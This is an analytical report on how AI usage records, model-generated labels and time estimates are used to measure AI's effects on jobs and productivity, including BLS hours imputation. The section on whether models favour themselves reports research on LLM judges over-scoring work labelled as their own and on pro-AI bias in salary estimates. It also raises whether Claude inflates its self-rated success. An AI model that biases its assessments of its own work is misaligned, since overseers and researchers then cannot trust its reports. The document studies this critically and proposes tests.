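The example below uses an invented occupation whose tasks are all feasible for AI according to the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.

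| Task | Share of working time | Recorded use of Claude | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 40% | Augmentation only | 0.20 |
| Entering data | 30% | Automation only | 0.30 |
| Preparing client meetings | 30% | Too little to count | 0 |
| Whole occupation | 100% | | 0.50 |

The score could change without the workers doing anything differently. It would rise to 0.70 if Claude labelled the report-writing as automation instead, and could fall to 0.30 if Claude matched those conversations to an editing task that belongs to another occupation.

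Anthropic reports that Claude covers 33 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with the 94 percent that are feasible according to the 2023 ratings. The figure for data entry keyers is 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, are in occupations that score zero because too few conversations matched their tasks. These workers may still use AI. If a bartender asks Claude to write a cocktail menu, the conversation may be classified under a writing task from another occupation.

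Only 3 percent of observed Claude use falls on tasks rated infeasible in 2023. This probably supports the ratings to some extent, but the figure may also reflect how conversations are classified. Because conversations consist of text, a classifier may tend to match them to tasks that involve text, most of which were rated feasible. The share would then be low even if the users' jobs were mostly physical.

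Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. But they found that 22- to 25-year-olds were about 14 percent less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that was barely statistically significant. Both findings depend on correctly identifying the exposed occupations, and random classification errors could hide a real rise in unemployment.

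### Microsoft's and OpenAI's studies

Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft had language models label each Copilot conversation twice, once for what the user wanted to accomplish and once for what the AI did. When a user is trying to repair a printer, the first label records the repair and the second records the AI's technical advice. The two labels help separate work that people might delegate to AI from work that they do with its help.

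A model also rates whether Copilot completed the request, which is hard to tell from a transcript. People often leave without saying whether an answer worked, and a confident wrong answer can look like a success. The rating models were OpenAI's, and Copilot relies largely on OpenAI's models too, so the ratings may miss the same mistakes Copilot makes. This could inflate scores for occupations where the AI's mistakes are hardest to spot.

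Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied ChatGPT Enterprise, which organizations buy for their staff. Their strongest result, which doesn't depend on a classifier, is that the amount of text ChatGPT produced for these customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among firms that had already adopted it by June 2025. Longer answers would also raise that total, so the sevenfold growth doesn't mean that people did seven times as much work with AI.

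The results on workers and tasks rely on AI labels. GPT-5 mini sorted users by job type and seniority, using only their job titles. A separate classifier put each message into one of 60 task categories. In a given week, more than half of active users had ChatGPT help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half used it for technical digital work.

OpenAI tested the task classifier on an internal set of conversations labelled by people and by models, but the paper gives no accuracy rate. It gives no error rate for job titles either, only a list of the most common titles in each group. "Assistant professor" is among the top five in the group for students, trainees and interns, and "Student" alone makes up 61 percent of that group. The researchers combine this group with entry-level staff as early-career workers, who send eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at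 the same organization. If the organizations in that analysis have a similar mix of titles, part of the difference may come from students doing coursework.

A language model also helped match customer accounts to publicly traded companies. A missed match would count a ChatGPT customer as a non-adopter, which would probably make adopters and non-adopters look more alike than they are.

| Records | Sample with task labels | Period | What gets a label | Labelled by |
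|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, fifth index report | 1 million conversations | February 5–12, 2026 | Whole conversation | Claude |
| Copilot | About 200,000 conversations | September 2024 | Whole conversation | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 8.7 million messages from 973 organizations | Six months after each adopted it | Single message | OpenAI's task classifier |

The Claude sample size comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, and the sample's dates come from Anthropic's March 2026 report. The Copilot sample comes from Yin and Ogut.

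### One product's users are not the workforce

Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 percent of US employment. By Yin and Ogut's count, they account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of the requests that businesses send through the API, which lets their own software call the model. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 percent of employment and account for 0.7 percent of conversations. Collecting more conversations from the same users doesn't reduce this imbalance.

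Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of exposure measure matters by running the same employment analysis with ten measures built from Claude and Copilot records. They used 13.1 million American Community Survey responses from 2015 to 2024. The estimated fall in employment after 2022 varied by a factor of 1.9 across the measures. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with a fall of 0.12 percentage points using Anthropic's earliest release of consumer usage records, and 0.22 points using the latest.

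Consumer and API data from the same releases even gave effects in opposite directions, although the API estimates were not statistically significant. Yin and Ogut argue that classification errors can't easily explain this, because both sets of records went through the same classifier. That argument isn't quite convincing, because requests written by a company's software look very different from a person's chat, and one classifier could make different mistakes on each.

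They then reweighted the measures to match the occupational mix of the workforce. The estimated employment effect shrank by 93 percent for Massenkoff and McCrory's measure and by 42 percent for Copilot's. The link between Massenkoff and McCrory's measure and BLS employment projections shrank by 45 percent.

The reweighting shows that the mix of users matters a great deal, but its results are hard to accept as corrected exposure scores. It moves customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers to the top, largely because so many people hold those jobs. It also requires an estimate of how many conversations come from each occupation, which Yin and Ogut infer from the tasks in the conversations because the public data don't record users' jobs.

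A company's usage records leave out people who don't use its product, so they can't show what share of the workers who do a task use AI for it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and found that this share was no higher than 70 percent for any task.

### A conversation doesn't reveal the user's job

O\*NET describes tasks partly by their purpose, while a conversation with a chatbot often shows only the basic activity, such as editing or looking something up. Bick and colleagues think this problem is general, and give the example of an economics professor who asks a chatbot to analyse some data. In O\*NET, this is part of researching topics in one's field, but a classifier that sees only the request may choose "Analyze data to identify trends", which O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

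The researchers compared the companies' records with four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey, from August 2025 to May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which ones the worker did, then which ones they used AI for. They grouped the answers and the companies' data into the same 332 work activities.

| Records compared with the survey | Correlation of shares | Correlation of ranks | Largest activity in the records |
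|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 | Editing written materials, 15.1% |
| Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 | Designing computer systems, 16.7% |
| Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 | Gathering information, 23.2% |

Only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists editing. Far more people edit, but O\*NET usually includes editing in other activities, such as preparing a report. The survey's largest activity, directing an organization's operations, accounts for just 4.1 percent of AI use.

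The very low correlations in the first column overstate the disagreement, because a single activity produces at least half of the total squared difference in each comparison. The ranks agree more closely, especially between companies, at 0.62 to 0.69. The survey is also an imperfect standard. It counts each task once per worker, whether the worker uses AI for it daily or occasionally, which spreads use more evenly across tasks. It also relies on an autocoder to suggest occupations to about 60 percent of workers, who then pick one.

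Part of the disagreement has nothing to do with classification. Bick and colleagues write a task's share of the records as

share = (task's share of all work × adoption rate × chats per use) / total chats

Suppose workers use AI equally often for two tasks, but one takes ten messages and the other takes one. The first task would have ten times the second's share in ChatGPT's data, which count messages, but the two could have equal shares in Claude's data, which count conversations.

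When a company does know its users' jobs, it can check how well tasks predict them. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) analysed more than 800,000 work messages from ChatGPT users who had stated their role. ChatGPT classified 61.5 percent of the messages as generic work, such as writing emails, 21.8 percent as typical of the user's own occupation, and 16.8 percent as typical of another. Of the non-generic messages, 43.5 percent were typical of another occupation, so guessing the user's job from the task would be wrong at least that often.

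Chin and Richmond conclude that AI is broadening people's jobs. That may be true, but a message with the wrong task label will often look like work from another occupation, and their figures can't separate such errors from real broadening. They also don't compare people's work with AI to what the same people did before they used it.

Anthropic has similar evidence from a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, whose answers it linked to their usage. Managers were 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. Some of the gap may come from who answered the survey, but much of it probably arises because managers use Claude for writing, analysis and coding, which the index counts as the work of writers, analysts and programmers.

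### When the classifier changes

The companies also control the classifiers and can change them from one release to the next. Anthropic's June 2026 report introduced continuous sampling and a new classifier for what Claude produces, such as a document or an app. An appendix describes further changes. The main text doesn't compare the old and new methods on the same conversations.

Documented cases of a new classifier altering one of these trends are hard to find. One reason may be that only the company can compare the old and new classifiers. Another is that usage itself changes at the same time. For example, Anthropic's March 2026 report describes coding work moving from Claude.ai to automated API workflows, which would lower the measured share of coding on Claude.ai even if people did more coding with Claude overall.

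In one case, however, the counting method seems to have reversed a trend. Yin and Ogut put computing's share of Claude conversations at 28 percent in the first release, 36 percent in the third and 32 percent in the fifth, an overall rise. But Axios reported Anthropic's own figure for the first release as 37.2 percent, and from that starting point the share fell. The first-release figures probably differ because the two calculations divide tasks among occupations in different ways.

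Between the first and fifth releases, 41.8 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Yin and Ogut attribute such shifts mainly to changes in who used Claude, pointing to new products such as the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic also released several versions of Claude in that period. If it changed the version that labels conversations too, outsiders couldn't tell whether an occupation moved because Claude's users changed or because the labeling did.

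Chatterji and colleagues limited their task analysis to messages from October 30, 2025 onward, when their task classifier's labels begin. This avoided mixing methods but cut the sample from 17.4 million messages to 8.7 million.

A company may also prefer some results to others, because a high success rate is good advertising and "augmentation" sounds better to worried workers than "automation". Nothing in these studies suggests that a company has adjusted its labels for this reason, but outsiders would struggle to detect it if one had.

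### Actual use, and who can check it

The best argument for these records, which Chatterji and colleagues make, is that they capture what people did, while surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to report. Anthropic found that requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and that the surge in tax questions dropped sharply the day after the April 15 filing deadline. A survey could not easily produce these figures. The figures also show that the classifier detects real changes in subject, but they don't show whether it can tell automation from augmentation or success from failure.

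Privacy limits who can check the labels. No researcher read individual customers' messages for the ChatGPT Enterprise study, and Chin and Richmond didn't read messages either. Anthropic could get an outside check without opening everyone's conversations by asking some of its survey respondents to label a few of their own sessions. They would record which job the work was for, whether they handed it over and whether they used the result, and Anthropic could compare their answers with Claude's labels.

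Researchers could also test the classifiers on public conversations. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that public collections could cover at most 38.6 percent of O\*NET's detailed work activities, which is enough for a useful test but leaves out most kinds of work. Outsiders would need the companies' classifiers or at least their exact instructions. OpenAI has published the instructions it gives GPT-5 mini for classifying job titles, so anyone can test them on titles with known answers. It has published only the list of categories for its task classifier.

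## Claude's estimates of the time Claude saves

Usage records can show that people ask Claude to write reports, but not how much time this saves them. In a November 2025 Anthropic study, *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long the work would have taken with and without its help. Claude estimated a time saving of about 80 percent. Scaled up to the whole economy, that saving would add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of US labour productivity (output per hour worked) for a decade, roughly doubling the recent rate.

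### Two estimates for each conversation

The conversations came from free and paid accounts on Claude.ai. Claude estimated two durations, neither of which was measured, in response to separate prompts. The first was how many hours "a competent professional would need" to do what the assistant had done, given the right skills, background information and tools. The second was how many minutes the user had spent on the work with Claude. The prompt for the second estimate included instructions to consider the number and complexity of the user's messages, realistic reading and typing speeds, and time for thinking and reviewing.

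time saved = 1 − (time with AI / time without AI)

The researchers matched the conversations to O\*NET tasks, as in the Economic Index, and took the median estimate for each task. Medians reduce the effect of outliers, such as programming tasks that Claude estimated would take a person years. By these estimates, the work would have taken an average of 1.4 hours without AI and cost $55 in wages. AI saved 84 percent of the time in the median conversation, but only 20 percent for checking diagnostic images and about 95 percent for compiling information from reports.

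### What agreement in ranking proves

In one of two checks on the estimates, Tamkin and McCrory reworded the prompt and ran it on 1,800 conversations whose users had agreed to share them. Claude's estimates from the different wordings correlated at 0.89 to 0.93. This shows that the estimates are consistent, but they could still all be too high.

The harder test used JIRA, a program in which software teams log their work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the titles and descriptions of 1,000 tasks and estimated the hours each would take. The researchers compared its estimates and the developers' own forecasts with the time the developers recorded.

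| Whose estimate | Rank correlation with recorded time | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude, after seeing ten examples with their true times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude ranked the tasks almost as well as people who knew the code. But as with the essay graders, correlation doesn't measure whether the estimates are too high or too low. Doubling every estimate of unaided time would increase the calculated saving without changing either correlation.

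The overall level of a model's time estimates can be far too high or too low. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) asked models how long they themselves would need for a task. GPT-5's answers had a correlation of 0.55 with its real times, but the leading models' median estimates were four to six times too long. Models seem better at estimating how long people take. In *Think Fast* (2026), their estimates of human times on test problems were off by a factor of about 1.7 on average, using the best of several prompts. That average counts both overestimates and underestimates, some of which would cancel out over thousands of conversations.

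Tamkin and McCrory report that Claude overestimated the length of short software tasks and underestimated that of long ones. Its estimates were too high overall, so they think real tasks may be slightly shorter than their figures suggest. But the test covers only half of the calculation, because nobody checked Claude's estimates of the time people spent working with it. The researchers also acknowledge that they have no real-world data to validate their estimates for the conversations.

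### What a transcript leaves out

Someone who gets a draft from Claude may spend half an hour checking its figures, find a mistake, and start a new conversation the next day to fix it. Claude is told in the prompt to include time spent applying its suggestions elsewhere, but it can't see that time and can only guess. Tamkin and McCrory say their results don't account for polishing the output outside the chat or returning to it in later sessions. Both would reduce the true saving.

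The estimate of the time without AI also has gaps. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried a version of Anthropic's method on its own staff. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts that seven employees produced with Claude Code in January 2026, and had GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. METR based the time with AI on the number of ten-minute windows in which the employee had typed something, so that time was at least partly measured. The employees seemed to work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI, and the researcher calls these figures a soft upper bound.

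Claude's estimates can overstate the time saved because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. When one employee reviewed eight code contributions, 3.5 were such tasks, accounting for about 47 percent of the estimated time without AI. Anthropic's staff have said they would otherwise have skipped 27 percent of the work they do with Claude. This extra work may be useful, but it didn't save the estimated hours, because nobody was going to spend them. The estimates can also be too high because METR's staff tend to do tasks they specialize in, and finish them faster than a generic engineer would.

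METR compared GPT-5's time estimates with 34 human estimates. The correlation between their logarithms was 0.83, far higher than Claude's 0.46 on the JIRA tasks, but GPT-5 still gave a longer time than the human in most cases.

Other omissions push the estimates of time saved down. Anthropic's comparison leaves out the time it takes to find a professional and explain the job. It also covers only chats, while METR's fastest employee usually had more than two agents running at once. By June 2026 Anthropic was writing that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

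### From one task to national growth

To get from conversations to the economy, Tamkin and McCrory use Hulten's theorem, a standard result for adding up efficiency gains. In their version,

gain in labour productivity = sum over all tasks of *w* × ln(time without AI / time with AI)

where *w* is the task's share of all US wages and ln is the natural logarithm. They get *w* by multiplying an occupation's share of total wages, from BLS data, by the share of its working time that goes to the task. Claude estimates that share as well. Tasks that don't appear in the sample count as no gain. The researchers assume that it takes ten years for everyone to adopt AI, so they spread the gain over a decade, which gives 1.8 points a year. Multiplying by labour's share of income, 0.6, gives growth of 1.1 points in total factor productivity, which measures output relative to capital and labour together.

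Suppose Claude estimates that a task takes 90 minutes by hand and 18 with AI, a saving of 80 percent. If the true times are 60 and 30 minutes, the saving is 50 percent. The table shows the national effect if the same errors apply to every task. Under the table's assumption that every task in the sample saves 80 percent, those tasks must account for about 11 percent of wages to produce the published 1.8 points.

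| | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Time saved | Added growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's estimates | 90 | 18 | 80% | 1.8 points |
| Only the time without AI corrected | 60 | 18 | 70% | 1.3 points |
| Only the time with AI corrected | 90 | 30 | 67% | 1.2 points |
| Both corrected | 60 | 30 | 50% | 0.8 points |

When the estimates change from 90 minutes without AI and 18 with it to 60 and 30, the time saving falls by only 30 percentage points, from 80% to 50%, but more than half of the growth disappears. This is because the growth depends on the logarithm of the speedup, which falls from fivefold to twofold. The 12-minute change in the time with AI accounts for more of the loss than the 30-minute change in the time without it, and nobody validated the estimate of the time with AI.

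The result depends even more on which tasks count. In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations and again got 1.8 points a year. But it counted a task's speedup only if the task appeared in at least 200 conversations, and it chose that minimum because it reproduced the earlier figure. The repeat therefore doesn't independently confirm the first estimate. With a minimum of 15, the result would have been about 5 points a year. The formula treats each task that meets the minimum as if AI would speed up every instance of it in the country, so 15 conversations in a million can represent the work of a whole occupation.

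The January report also adjusts for failed tasks. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67 percent of the Claude.ai conversations and 49 percent of the API records. Multiplying each task's gain by its success rate lowers the added growth to 1.2 points for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API. Anthropic justifies this fairly generous method by supposing that workers use AI only on the parts of a task where it works, which they would have to know in advance. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, instead counts the time an expert spends reviewing the output, trying again and, if nothing works, doing the job by hand. If the 18 minutes in the example produce a usable result 67 percent of the time, and otherwise the worker spends the full 90 minutes as well, the average is about 48 minutes, a saving of 47 percent. The added growth would then be about 0.7 points.

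Finally, Anthropic considered bottlenecks. A teacher who plans lessons faster still spends as long in the classroom. If the tasks within a job are hard to substitute for one another, the added growth falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 percentage points before any adjustment for failure. If workers can easily shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up, it rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that AI stays at its 2025 level for ten years, which has already proved far too pessimistic. Tamkin and McCrory present theirs as an exercise, not a prediction. Better models could well push real growth above 1.8 points, but that wouldn't show that the estimates of time saved in 2025 were right.

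### Trials that time people

Controlled trials avoid many of these problems because they time people on whole tasks, with and without AI. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that trials have mostly found smaller savings, and list 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, as well as losses. According to the literature review in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), the 56 percent comes from programmers using GitHub Copilot, the 26 percent from field experiments with developers, and the 14 percent from customer-support agents. The last two are increases in output, so they should be converted before being listed as time savings. Producing 26 percent more in the same hours means spending about 21 percent less time on each task, and producing 14 percent more means spending about 12 percent less.

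The best-known case of AI slowing people down is METR's trial of early 2025, which Davison describes in *Does AI really make coding faster?* Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to speed them up by 24 percent. It made their tasks take 19 percent longer, but afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by 20 percent.

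That last finding also weakens the case for checking Claude against people's own estimates. These developers had just done the work and got even the direction of the effect wrong. More recently, METR examined research at Anthropic, where employees using the best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Over the past year, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before. These numbers don't contradict each other, because they measure different things and a laboratory's progress also depends on computing power. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the staff polls very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into their answers.

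METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. METR (2026) reports the results alongside the first.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people in the second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits in the second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer results are consistent with AI having made no difference, and METR doesn't trust either of them. Many developers now refuse to work without AI, even when METR pays them $50 an hour (it paid $150 in the first trial, so money may explain some of the refusals). Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, a saving of 90 percent. Some never finished the tasks for which METR had forbidden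 AI. Others couldn't say how long a task took, because they worked on something else while their agents ran.

If developers keep the tasks that AI speeds up most out of a trial, the trial can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. With AI, six take 54 minutes each and four take 12 minutes each, so AI saves 38 percent of the total time. If the developer leaves those four faster tasks out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 10 percent.

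The first trial was also somewhat affected by this. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. METR thinks its newer estimates are probably a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, using values deliberately chosen to favour a large effect, and estimates a speedup of 20 percent.

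That is still far from 80 percent, but the gap doesn't prove that Claude's estimates are wrong. METR studied the people with the least to gain, experts working on code they knew well. The Claude sample contains tasks people chose to bring to a chatbot, from invoices to lesson plans, and AI may save 80 percent of the time on a memo and none on an obscure bug. The trials cast more doubt on the national figure, which assumes that AI saves as much time on all tasks of a given kind as on the ones people chose to give Claude.

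The same formula can also be applied to measured times. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time taken by 8 percent. The paper projects this forward and multiplies three numbers: the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9 percent), the average productivity gain on them (175.1 percent) and labour's share of costs (57 percent). The result is a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years, close to Anthropic's 1.8 points a year. The similarity means little, because the paper's figure includes the effect of a decade of better models, while Anthropic's is based on no improvement in models.

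### Do models favour themselves, or AI in general?

Anthropic benefits commercially if Claude is found to save a lot of time. That is a reason to check Claude's estimates, but it isn't evidence that Claude's judgement is biased. A model's judgement can be biased in its own favour without anyone intending it, and a company can pick flattering results even from an unbiased model. Only testing the models can show whether they are biased.

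Language models that grade answers often prefer their own, which researchers call self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model may score its own answers highly because they are better, which can make the bias look larger than it is. It therefore compares the model's scores with a separate reference judgement of quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) looks at cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong. It counts as bias only how much more the judge favours its own wrong answers than wrong answers from a similarly capable model.

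The bias can disappear with controls of this kind. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference when models weren't told whose work they were judging, and even a small effect in the opposite direction. But models gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as someone else's. The higher scores appeared whether or not the label was true.

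Anthropic's prompts were not blind, since the prompt about unaided time refers to "the Assistant" and the prompt about time with AI names Claude. A model that overrated its own work might overestimate how long a person would need to match it and underestimate how long they would need to check it. Both errors would raise the estimated time saved. Whether this happens is unknown, because Chae and colleagues tested scores, not durations. The more obvious risk is in the January report, where Claude rates its own success. If the true success rate on Claude.ai were 50 percent instead of 67, the discounted growth figure would fall from 1.2 percentage points to 0.9. Anthropic compared such ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts and describes Claude's ratings only as directionally accurate.

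There is better evidence that models favour AI as a subject. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026), 11 models estimated salaries for real jobs. Their estimates were 11.0 percent too high for AI jobs and 3.5 percent too high for closely matched non-AI jobs. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimates by 10.2 percent, although the matched AI jobs paid only 2.7 percent more. The bias was in the same direction for all 11 models.

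This result is about salaries, so it doesn't show that models exaggerate the time AI saves, but it gives a sense of how large such a bias might be. If a bias of 10 percent inflated every estimate of unaided time, removing it would lower Anthropic's figure from 1.8 to about 1.7 points. The errors in the 90-minute example have ten times that effect, and they can be explained without favouritism. Claude's estimates were also too high on the JIRA tasks, where the prompt didn't mention AI, and GPT-5's were too high for work done with Claude, a competitor's product.

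Anthropic doesn't appear to have sought the largest number either. It assumed no gain on tasks it hadn't observed, preferred an estimate of 1.8 points to one of 5, and later published the discounts that lowered the figure to about 1. It also published its prompts, so anyone can run them on other conversations.

An experiment could separate the possible errors. Volunteers would do real tasks, randomly assigned to be done with or without Claude, while software recorded their time, including any checking and repairs. Models from several companies would then use the transcripts to estimate how long the tasks took with Claude and would have taken without it, with the assistant's name changed at random. If the estimates changed with the name, the models would be favouring themselves or their rivals. If the estimates were too high under every name, Anthropic could measure by how much and correct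 the national figure. The volunteers would have to accept doing some tasks without AI, which METR found increasingly hard to arrange.

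## Hours, prices and official productivity figures

If AI adds 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, the gain should eventually appear in the productivity figures that BLS publishes every quarter. BLS calculates them from hours worked and price-adjusted output, and machine learning helps produce both. One model helps estimate unpaid overtime, and another sorts a department store's products for the Consumer Price Index (CPI). Both models are far simpler than a language model, and their errors are probably small. But AI's effect on productivity so far is also small by business executives' estimates, so modest errors from any source could hide it.

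### From hours paid to hours worked

Most of the data on hours come from a monthly survey of employers, who report the hours they pay for. Productivity figures need the hours people actually work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics described its current way of getting from one to the other in a 2022 article:

hours worked = weekly hours paid × paid-time-off ratio × off-the-clock ratio × 52

The paid-time-off ratio, from a separate survey of employers, removes holidays, vacations and sick leave. The off-the-clock ratio, from the Current Population Survey of households, adds the work that salaried staff do beyond their paid hours. In the last quarter of 2021, private nonfarm employers paid for about 4.4 billion hours a week. Multiplying that by the two ratios, about 0.924 and 1.037, and by 52 weeks gives roughly 219 billion hours worked a year.

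The BLS off-the-clock ratio, which compares the hours people work with their paid hours after subtracting leave, averaged 1.043 between 2006 and 2021. A 40-hour week comes to about 37 hours once leave is spread over the year, so salaried staff who average 41 hours work about 10 percent more than that. Although only about 39 percent of employees are salaried, this difference is enough to raise the ratio for all employees to 1.041.

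BLS tells employers to report the standard workweek for salaried staff, so if AI lets an accountant stop working in the evenings, the employer still reports 40 hours. The productivity figures can reflect the time saved only through the off-the-clock ratio.

Employees account for almost 90 percent of all hours, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity Hours Data Information*. The self-employed and unpaid family workers account for the rest. They report their working hours directly in the household survey, so BLS doesn't need to adjust those hours.

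### What the off-the-clock model fills in

The Department of Labor's AI inventory lists a deployed tool that uses machine learning "to impute missing off-the-clock work data" for productivity calculations. The inventory gives no accuracy figures and doesn't name the published series that the tool affects. An earlier copy lists the tool as "Current Population Survey Off-the Clock (CPS OTC) Prediction", so it is almost certainly the model in the 2022 article.

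Respondents report their own hours, and the model fills in two other facts that BLS needs to work out how many of those hours were paid. The inventory's description could be misread as saying that the model estimates hours worked.

The survey asks whether a worker is paid by the hour only in a household's fourth and eighth months in the sample, so BLS has no answer for about three-quarters of respondents. It asks about pay for time off only when someone was away for the whole week, so BLS also doesn't know whether a worker who took part of the week off was paid for that time.

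BLS fills both gaps with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. Each tree divides respondents using a random selection of characteristics, such as age, education, occupation and usual hours. The average of the trees' predictions is quite accurate, even though single trees predict poorly. The result is a probability, so if a respondent represents 2,400 workers and has a 75 percent probability of hourly pay, BLS treats 1,800 of them as hourly and 600 as salaried.

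BLS assumes that hourly workers get paid for every hour they work, so only full-time salaried workers can have off-the-clock hours. A respondent who worked 46 hours adds six off-the-clock hours if BLS knows that she is paid a salary for a 40-hour week. If the model instead estimates a 75 percent probability that she is paid hourly, she adds only 1.5 hours.

The model affects the quarterly Productivity and Costs figures for hours worked, output per hour and hourly compensation in large sectors such as nonfarm business and manufacturing. It is not used to calculate the unemployment rate or the monthly count of jobs.

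The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began using the method in November 2022. The method raised estimated hours by an average of 3.3 percent according to the article, or 2.8 percent according to BLS's *A New Methodology for Estimating Hours Worked for U.S. Labor Productivity Measurement*. BLS avoided a large break in the series by recalculating hours back to 2006 and linking the older figures to the new level. Long-run growth barely changed, although annualized growth rates under the old and new methods differed by more than a percentage point in a few quarters.

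### How old working habits could persist in the data

A model trained before people changed how they work can reproduce old work patterns in new data. For example, if AI cuts unpaid overtime so that the true off-the-clock ratio falls from 1.03 to 1.01 while output stays the same, a model that BLS relies on could still produce 1.03.

| Per 100 paid hours worked | True | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked before AI | 103 | 103 |
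| Hours worked with AI | 101 | 103 |
| Output, before and with AI | $10,300 | $10,300 |
| Output per hour with AI | $101.98 | $100.00 |

BLS would overstate hours by 2.0 percent and understate productivity by 1.9 percent. The whole gain from AI would disappear.

The real error would be much smaller, because the model affects only the cases with missing answers, and respondents report their hours worked even in those. So if salaried people work less, the ratio falls even when the model doesn't change. An outdated model could still get the share of salaried workers wrong. Using BLS's simplified figures, suppose the true share is 39 percent but the model estimates 41 percent in the three-quarters of the sample where it fills in pay status. Hours would then be about 0.15 percent too high.

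The model probably also adapts over time, because a quarter of the sample supplies new answers about pay status every month. BLS doesn't say how often it retrains the model, but a footnote about the pandemic implies that it normally uses current data. In early 2020, many people whom BLS considered temporarily laid off appeared in the survey as absent without pay. To keep them from distorting the model of paid time off for March to August 2020, BLS trained it on data from the same months of 2019.

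That was a reasonable choice, but the model could not account for a major change. Pabilonia, Palmer and Stewart (2023) point out in *Hours of Work during the COVID-19 Pandemic* that a new federal law gave many workers two weeks of fully paid sick leave from April 2020. A model based on 2019 would probably have treated too little of the time off as paid. By itself, that would make the off-the-clock ratio too low and productivity too high.

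Conventional methods can also assume that past behaviour will continue. BLS calculates the official paid-time-off ratio without AI, using December data on the leave that employees earn and filling in the quarters between, so the ratio largely missed the surge in leave in spring 2020. Pabilonia and colleagues built an alternative, partly with a machine-learning method called random forests, that tracked the leave people actually took and so responded faster to the change. It raised estimated productivity growth in the second quarter of 2020 from 18.0 to 23.3 percent at an annual rate and lowered the next quarter's from 7.5 to 2.8 percent.

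The 40-hour week built into the formula may be a bigger problem for measuring AI's effects than the model. BLS usually assumes that full-time salaried staff are paid for no more than 40 hours a week, and it subtracts any paid time off from that. The table shows one such employee, whose employer reports a 40-hour week throughout.

| | Hours worked | Paid hours worked | BLS ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
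| Before AI | 46 | 40 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| AI replaces some evening work | 42 | 40 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| AI also lets her leave early on full pay | 36 | 36 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

BLS captures the first saving in full. In the last row, it treats the four hours below 40 as paid time off and excludes them from the off-the-clock calculation. But the paid-time-off ratio covers only formal leave, so these hours stay in the total as hours worked. Better imputation wouldn't help, because even an accurate estimate would count them as paid. If AI shortens many salaried workers' weeks in this way, official productivity figures will miss part of the gain.

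Respondents may also report their old hours out of habit. Frazis and Stewart, whose research BLS cites, compared the household survey with time diaries. They found that the survey's hours were accurate on average, but that more educated workers overstated theirs. These workers are often in the occupations most exposed to AI. If they keep answering "45" after AI has cut their week to 42 hours, a model of pay status cannot correct the error.

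BLS could check the imputation with fairly little work by calculating the off-the-clock ratio for only the respondents who had just reported whether they were paid by the hour, and comparing it with the ratio for the full sample. The smaller sample would give noisier results, especially for single industries, but a gap that widened over several years would suggest that the model was going out of date.

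### Scanner data and the price of output

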